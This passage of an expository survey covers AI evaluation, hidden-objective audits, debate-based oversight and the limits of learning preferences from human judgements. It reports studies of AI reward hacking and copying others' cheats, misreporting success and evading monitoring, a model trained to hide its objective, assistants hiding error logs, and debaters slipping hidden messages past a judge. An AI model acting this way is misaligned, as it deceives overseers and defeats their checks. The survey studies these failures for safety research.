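| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
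| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These results are a good argument for testing, because buyers could hardly have guessed such differences from the developers' descriptions of their training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of the training data.

But the percentages may not carry over to other settings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had gone through, 94 percent copied it. A model could therefore do well when tested alone but badly in a team.

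Models may also behave better because they notice they are being tested. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the recreated evaluation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or awareness of the evaluation. Records of ordinary use partly avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent and evading monitoring in about another 2 percent.

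### Audits of models and of preference data

Behaviour tests check for problems that the tester has thought of, while in an audit, investigators look for any undesired goal and try to find its cause. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden objective to test whether such audits work.

Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit errors it had seen only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. The three with access to its internal parameters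 and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The result is encouraging for audits, but the hidden goal was probably easier to find than most because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. The experiment also suggests that a regulator who can only chat with a model would have difficulty auditing it.

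Auditors can also examine the judgements before anyone trains a model on them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish the two answers in each comparison, then estimates which features help an answer win. In seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of what a less transparent model could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, for example, while the judges in two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples made the resulting model much safer without reducing its general performance. Such an audit might have shown OpenAI that its contractors were rewarding InstructGPT for hedging.

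### How much a clean result proves

One confirmed failure proves that a system can fail, but passing every test only puts a likely upper limit on how often it fails. If a policy misbehaves in 1 percent of cases, the chance that 100 independent tests all miss this is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent. With 300 tests the chance falls to 5 percent, so 300 passes in a row rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with about 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 passing tests. A system that answers a billion questions a day could pass all 300,000 and still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

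This calculation assumes the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. Testing a heart allocation policy on more of last year's patients would not show how well it would work if the donor supply changed. Certificates like those of Brown and colleagues avoid needing huge samples by assuming the agent follows one simple reward everywhere. Without some such assumption, no finite set of tests can establish anything with certainty about a case outside it.

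Cheating can also distort the results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. Asking the model whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. CyberScoop reports that models in AISI's study failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half called the cheating wrong when a user challenged them.

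Every test also needs someone who can tell a pass from a fail. This is easy when an agent deletes another team's file, but much harder when it gives a long technical argument for one heart policy over another. For such arguments, some researchers propose having a second AI system argue the other side before a judge.

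## The case for letting AI systems debate before a judge

A judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to assess the decisive point once an opponent has found it. Suppose a panel has to approve a policy for allocating donor hearts, and an AI system gives it a 400-page report that no member can check alone. A second AI system, rewarded for finding faults, points out that the survival forecast on page 212 leaves out everyone who died within a week of joining the waiting list. A doctor on the panel could check that claim in an hour, and if it is true, the report's conclusion may be wrong. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through contests like this.

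### The rules of the game

Two AI systems see the same question and each give an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so if the winner's reward is 1, the loser's is −1. The systems train by playing against copies of themselves, as the best Go programs do, which keeps the two sides equally strong.

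In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. Alice can't then switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. Her best strategy is to open with the best destination, since Bob can beat any other answer by naming a better one.

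The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that lies will usually lose to an opponent of equal strength, and both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one, unlike lawyers, who have to argue for the side that hired them. An agent can also win by showing that the question is too hard to settle, which gives it a reason to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

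The zero-sum rule gives each agent a reason to expose the other's lies. If both agents were instead rewarded for being honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward, because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty.

Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points to win, even if her other points are good. This keeps debates short, because they follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant. After training, developers can use an agent's first answer without holding a debate. They can also train a reward model on human verdicts and use it to judge most of the practice debates.

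### One step out of a thousand

Suppose a hospital wants to know how long its waiting list will be in 1,000 days, and a fixed formula calculates each day's length from the previous day's. Alice gives a figure for day 1,000, and Bob says it is wrong. The judge only has time to check one day's calculation.

Alice first has to state her figure for day 500. If it is wrong, she made an error in the first 500 days. If it is right, the error came later. Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat the procedure on that half. In this example, Alice's calculation goes wrong on day 618.

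| Round | Alice gives her figure for day | Bob's reply | Days still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Right | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Wrong | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | Wrong | 501–625 |
| 4 | 562 | Right | 563–625 |
| 5 | 593 | Right | 594–625 |
| 6 | 609 | Right | 610–625 |
| 7 | 617 | Right | 618–625 |
| 8 | 621 | Wrong | 618–621 |
| 9 | 619 | Wrong | 618–619 |
| 10 | 618 | Wrong | 618 |

The judge applies the formula to the figure for day 617, which both sides accept. The result differs from Alice's figure for day 618, so Bob wins.

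Alice could not have escaped detection by inventing other figures along the way. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct figure and ends with a wrong one, so it must contain at least one wrong step. If Alice had been honest, every step would have been correct, and Bob's challenge would have led the judge to a correct calculation. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a million steps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30.

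This works only if Bob can tell which of Alice's figures are wrong. The calculation must also involve no randomness, but a realistic forecast includes random events such as deaths and donations. Alice could assume that no donor appears on day 1, none on day 2, and so on. Each assumption is plausible on its own, so a judge who checks one day finds nothing wrong, but 1,000 days in a row without a donor are extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

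### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to measure how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one agent may propose a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. A school timetable without clashes, for example, is easy to check but can be very hard to find. If an opponent may reply, Alice wins when she has a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob says next. Each further turn adds a layer:

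there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … the judge accepts (q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here q is the question, Alice chooses x₁ and x₃, and Bob chooses x₂. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

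Board games with a limit on the number of turns show why. The first player can force a win if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on until the first player has won. This condition has the same form as the line above. Two perfect players can settle who should win from a given position by playing it out, and a novice who knows the rules can judge the result by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

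The theorem is the best theoretical argument for debate, because it suggests that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, may limit what people can supervise. But it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Debates about handwritten digits

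The same researchers tried the game on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network that saw only four or six of the pixels with ink on them.

In the main version, the liar had to name a digit in advance, and the judge chose between the two digits named. The researchers ran a separate debate for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any lie won. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

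| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest wins, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest debater had a clear advantage, and most of it depended on making the liar commit to one answer. The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater could reveal only pixels with ink, so it could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

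The experiment is weaker evidence that having an opponent helps, because it compares debate with randomly chosen pixels. A single honest agent choosing informative pixels would presumably have beaten those too.

### Treatment decisions that can survive an objection

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) made the missing comparison while using debate to train a decision procedure, or policy. The study used the hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, the policy uses 44 facts about the patient, such as heart rate and age, to choose one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

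One debater argues for the treatment chosen by the policy in training, and the other for the treatment chosen by a baseline policy. They take turns revealing facts about the patient, six in all, and the judge decides which treatment the six facts support better. The policy then learns from a mixed reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × debate reward

The clinical reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller adjustments along the way for signs of organ failure. The debate reward is 5 for winning, −5 for losing and 0 for a tie. The weight λ sets how much it matters that the policy can justify its decisions.

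The judge was a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on comparisons between two treatments. Given six random facts, it preferred the treatment the doctors had actually given 65 percent of the time. When trained debaters chose six facts in support of that treatment, the figure rose to nearly 90 percent. An agent trained without an opponent to pick convincing facts did about as well.

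The researchers then let an adversary choose half of the facts to support the other treatment. The judge's accuracy stayed at about 85 percent with the agents trained by debate but fell to 38 percent with the agent trained alone. Training against an opponent made the evidence much harder to overturn, but no more persuasive when no adversary opposed it.

The judge strongly favoured the decisions of policies trained with the debate reward over those of the baseline policy. Estimates from held-out patient records suggest that training with this reward reduced survival only slightly. Policies trained on debates also agreed with the doctors' choices about as often as policies trained with a judge who saw all 44 facts. A doctor checking such decisions might therefore need to read only a small part of each record.

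However, no person judged these debates. The researchers assumed that the doctors' treatment was always the better one and compared it with a treatment picked at random. A decision therefore counted as "justifiable" if it resembled what doctors had done, so a judge trained this way could reject a better treatment that no doctor had thought of. Sukovic and Radanovic also acknowledge that real judges would disagree, and that debaters could learn to exploit the judges' biases.

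### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In both experiments, the evidence consisted of single facts that nobody could fake. But an argument in words can have hundreds of steps, and a debater can invent them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

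For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with exactly two prime factors, both very large. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these two statements is false. But to say which, he would need to know roughly where the factors are, and working that out amounts to factoring the number. This is so hard that widely used encryption depends on the difficulty.

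The halving procedure fails in the same way. If Bob can't tell which half contains the error, he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so Alice would win nearly every debate about a false answer.

Bob can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two cases apart.

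They also explain how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for this statement, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, several of the statements will probably be false, and false assumptions can support almost any conclusion. The debater doesn't need to know which statements are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

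They conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws. This excludes a lot of expert knowledge. An experienced surgeon may be rightly confident that a patient will not survive an operation, but unable to explain why in steps that a layperson could check.

### Writing out the whole argument

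One reply is to make Alice write down every step. Bob can then read the whole argument to look for the flaw instead of guessing where it is, and the judge checks only the step he points to. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

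Their method also handles chance and disagreement among judges. Suppose Alice has to decide whether a study of whether caffeine helps students learn has a clear methodological flaw. She estimates that 75 percent of people would say it does. To turn this into a yes or no, Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is 0.75 or less, the answer is yes. The result is random as long as one of them picked at random, so Alice can't arrange a run of improbable events like the 1,000 days without a donor. If Bob disputes the 75 percent, the question goes to human judges, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her estimate.

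For this to work, small errors in the individual judgements must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The proof assumes that if no judgement's probability is off by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability is off by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K but does not depend on the length of the argument.

That number can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the method as written draws about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, because it checks Alice's estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point. A practical version would have to be much less precise.

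More basically, the complete argument must exist in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this form can be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own calculation is short. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately. The method tolerates judges who vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when judges are simply wrong about some questions.

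### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a second reply, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim the judge can decide directly. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

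Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and says that exactly one of them is false, so he gives the whole claim no chance at all. Alice has to bet against one of his estimates. If she says that 90 percent is too low and the subclaim is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

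0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She does no better by saying the estimate is too high. But if all ten subclaims are true and Bob still says 90 percent, Alice gains 0.1 every time. So Bob loses if he pretends there is a flaw, but not if there is one and he doesn't know where it is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates good enough to stop a dishonest Alice from gaining an advantage on average, using not much more computing than she does. But the procedure their proof uses to construct these estimates needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find the estimates some other way. The upper limit on Bob's computing also grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, by a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

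The main condition is *stability*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, where ε is small, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. If 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, 200ε of them are wrong on average, so the chance that 50 or more are wrong is at most 200ε / 50, or 4ε, which gives this argument a ρ of 4. A proof with 300 steps that all have to be correct has a ρ of 300.

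Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, getting a useful signal takes on the order of 4⁵, or about a thousand, debates. If Bob had to find the flaw by choosing at random among ten subclaims in each round, it would take about 100,000.

An honest Alice needs at least one stable way to break down her claim, and she has to know the answer to every subclaim in it. If she has no such breakdown, the judge will reject her claim even if it is true, but will be no more likely to accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs by computer and saving debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Forecasts about heart transplants probably do, unless they depend on one critical assumption.

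The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. In July 2026, the researchers published a corrected definition of stability after three new co-authors found an error in the original theorem behind the guarantee. That same month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presented methods in which one AI system proves its answer, instead of two systems competing.

### How little the judge has to read

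Even if a debate is very long, the judge may need to see almost none of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits (the ones and zeros) that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They consider a calculation made by a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes

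log₂(s) + 3 bits

The judge needs to read 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates, and 33 for about a billion. More generally, the paper proves that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads a bit. The assumption about the judge matters because misreading one of those 23 bits can reverse the verdict.

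### What a few wrong verdicts can cost

Most of this theory concerns whether the honest side can win before a judge whose standards the debaters know. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies whether debaters can learn to answer a series of questions correctly when they see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. Let d be the number of mistakes the best learner makes if every verdict is right, and let k be the number of wrong verdicts. For some problems, every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes. The paper also describes a method that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average for any problem with a finite d.

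Learners who are told the answer after each question cope much better with the judge's errors, making about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. Suppose d is 20 and 50 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong. Leaving out constant factors, a learner who sees the answers would make roughly 100 mistakes, while one who learns from debates could make 1,000. So a judge who is wrong 0.5 percent of the time could produce a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

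The researchers constructed these worst cases, and a judge's mistakes may do less harm in real problems. But the cases are a reason not to assume that if the judge is nearly always right, the system will be too.

Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In one of their examples, opposed debaters can get half of all answers wrong, while debaters who work together to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. In practice, though, cooperating debaters might deceive the judge together. The example assumes that they want to find the right answer, and making AI systems want this is what developers are trying to achieve.

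### Honest debaters with other aims

A debater who can win with true statements can still choose which ones to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. In a debate about heart policies, a debater could support the better policy with true examples that all make one hospital look bad.

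The researchers study this in the method where Alice states a probability for each step. Small deviations don't affect who wins, so she could report 70.1 percent instead of 70 to hint at neglected maintenance, or 69.9 percent to hint at another cause. One such number reveals almost nothing, but a long debate can reveal a lot if she always shifts her numbers in the same direction.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge a consistent drift over many rounds as well as a single bad estimate. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a drift one-tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. In their theorem, an honest Alice wins at least 60 percent of debates about true claims, while an Alice whose drift is large enough to detect wins less than 1 percent. The judge has to do more work, and the check covers only this one way of sending a hidden message, so it would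 not stop a debater from choosing true examples with an ulterior motive.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues drafted one for AI systems trained by debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it.

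A case for debate would first have to assume that the judges' errors are rare and don't all point the same way. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Experiments can test how well people and AI models judge debates about facts. But a debate about values, such as the trade-off between years of life and deaths on the waiting list, may have no right verdict, in which case the result would depend on who the judge is.

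The developer would also have to show that the important arguments are either short enough to write out or still hold if they contain a few errors, and that training leads the debaters to argue honestly. The system must then stay honest in use, when no human judge is watching. The guarantees allow for a small share of wrong answers, so the system must be used only where an occasional wrong answer does no serious harm. A tool that drafts options for a hospital committee might meet that condition, but a system that allocates donor hearts without review would not. And if the debaters can pursue other aims through honest statements, the developer must also argue that honest answers are enough to make the system safe.

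*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers build safety cases in general. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. Safety cases for AI alignment have mostly tried to justify a finished system at release. Engineers following the older practice for a heart allocation system would ask, while designing it, what could go wrong if a hospital entered false data. A debate about the system's answers might not raise that question.

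## Do people's judgements reveal what they want?

Every method described so far relies on human judgement. People compare answers, weigh yearly results, negotiate rules or decide who won a debate, and a system treats their verdicts as evidence of what they want. But verdicts also reflect people's mistakes, so the system has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Some researchers argue that it could not do this even with unlimited verdicts.

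### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a volunteer compares many pairs of heart patients in which one patient is sicker and the other would gain more years of life from a transplant. The volunteer always chooses the sicker patient. At least three explanations fit these choices.

| What the volunteer wants | How the volunteer chooses |
|---|---|
| The sickest patient comes first | Without mistakes |
| The patient who would gain the most years comes first | Always believes that the sicker patient would gain more, whatever the figures say |
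| The healthiest patient comes first | Always picks the worse option by this standard |

All three predict the same choice for every pair, but they call for different policies. If the second is true, a system that serves the volunteer's goal should give the heart to the patient the volunteer rejected. Asking the volunteer to explain may not help, because the explanation could contain the same mistake.

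In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a person's goal into choices a *planner*. It includes all of the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. So even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation cannot rule out any goal.

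Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that their only goal is to perform exactly the actions they perform.

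The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally rather than prove it. They do show that favouring simple explanations cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite, since reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the explanation.

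The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation.

Reward learning avoids the problem by assuming something about people's mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people tend to choose what is better by their own standard and make mistakes at random. This excludes the third explanation in the table but makes the learner confuse the second with the first. Armstrong and Mindermann remain hopeful because people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope to find a minimal set that a learner could start from. Their argument is decisive against learning goals from behaviour alone, but much weaker against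 a learner that starts with good assumptions.

Stronger assumptions about how people choose let an observer learn more about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but cannot reliably learn how much better it is than the others. An observer who also assumes a precise formula for how often people pick each option, given its value to them, can recover the values themselves. A hospital needs such values to decide how many years of life outweigh a given risk of death.

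### Rewards that fit the same data

Even if people make no systematic mistakes, several rewards may fit their judgements equally well. A reward is *partially identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow down the possibilities but still leave more than one. The ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining rewards lead to the same decisions, for example when they differ only by potential-based rewards.

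In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much different kinds of data can reveal about a person's rewards. They found that perfectly consistent comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones. Suppose a judge always ranks three outcomes in the same order. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. But a system with the first set would choose the middle outcome over a coin toss between the best and the worst, and a system with the second set would choose the coin toss. If the judge instead makes mistakes exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the error rate for each pair of outcomes shows how far apart their rewards are.

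The ambiguity can become harmful when a system moves to a new setting. Suppose a learner watches surgeons decide whether to use a risky kind of donor heart. Half of these transplants succeed, and waiting for another heart has a value of 1.

| Reward | Success | Failure | Average at 50% success | Average at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the surgeons want | 10 | −6 | 2 | 8.4 |
| A rival that fits their choices | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

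Both rewards give the risky heart an average of 2, so both explain why the surgeons use it. If a better way of preserving hearts then raised the success rate to 90 percent, the surgeons would be even keener to use these hearts, but a system that had learned the rival reward would stop using them and wait.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner sees only which actions people choose, and the reward can depend on what happens next, the data do not constrain the learned reward of an action whose likely results have changed. In this example, asking judges to compare a success directly with a failure would solve the problem, but such comparisons would give no information about events that were impossible in the original setting. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several settings. Here, a second hospital with a different success rate would be enough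 if the surgeons' choices also showed how strongly they preferred each option.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge may have clear and stable goals but not know what the system did, as when people judged a robotic hand from flat images. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case, assuming that the judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares options using both. Standard RLHF then rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks to the judge.

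In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and the judge reads only the log. The assistant can install the software openly, install it while hiding any error messages, or skip the installation. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. On average, installing openly is then worth 1 and hiding errors −1.

A silent log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, a silent log looks worth −0.6. Hiding errors then looks worth (4 − 0.6) / 2 = 1.7, more than the 1 for installing openly, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, training stops favouring hiding only if the judge thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least a third.

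Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system looks better than the best policy would because the judge overestimates it more. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different failure, *overjustification*, in which the system performs worse in order to make a good impression. In a second example, the assistant produces a long log that the user doesn't want, because the judge would otherwise assume that it had skipped a step. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the judge, at least one of these failures occurs whenever RLHF favours a worse policy over the best one.

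An obvious remedy is to tell the learner what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had missed the best policy. Given the judge's exact beliefs, the learner found the best policy in three cases, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors. The learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the judge's answers, so a reward that strongly favours hiding errors also fits those answers.

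Specifying a judge's beliefs about every detail of a complex task would also be hopeless. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling only the features that people care about, such as whether the robotic hand has grasped the ball. If a judge praises a hand that is only in front of the ball, believing that it has grasped the ball, a learner that accounts for this belief can credit the praise to grasping.

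The proposal still needs assumptions about what people value. In one example, a judge looks at a small grid from below and evaluates a hand that should press a button. The judge can't tell a scene from its mirror image. A reward that adds a point for pressing in one position and subtracts a point in the mirror-image position therefore fits the judge's answers as well as the true reward does. This ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that the judge doesn't care which way round the scene is. That assumption is normative, though easy to accept. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. They suggest that large AI models could supply the features and beliefs, but leave testing this to others.

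Judges also have beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. A fast route past a steep drop is a good choice only for a robot that won't fall. A study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their stated preferences.

The judge could instead ask the system what it did. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an agent can learn to predict the mistakes the judge makes in training, every robustly capable agent will give the answer the judge would accept, even when that answer is false.

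### Different answers to the same question

All of this assumes that people have a fixed goal to reveal. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. The researchers analysed only participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in a first study and 52 in a second.

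When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals also gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time. On the three pairs in the second study that divided people, participants departed from their own usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited three. They also differed in weight, dependents and ability to work. Overall, 53 percent of answers favoured the first patient. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

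People do not seem to change their answers out of carelessness. On the pair just described, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when the two patients scored nearly equal under the weights the researchers had fitted to their other choices. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgement.

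These reversals are not necessarily a problem for reward learning, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people will waver over close decisions. But the study also found signs that participants changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from having only 60 answers per session, but when the researchers simulated people who followed one rule perfectly, the models' predictions matched for 89 percent of pairs.

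If so, a single survey may capture only a passing mood. Close decisions also reveal the most about how a person trades one factor against another, so the answers a learner needs most are the least reliable. The participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and surgeons or patients might answer more consistently. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used data from a Duke University survey of the same design. Giving the models a measure of how consistently each person answered raised or lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

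### Teaching people to answer as the learner expects

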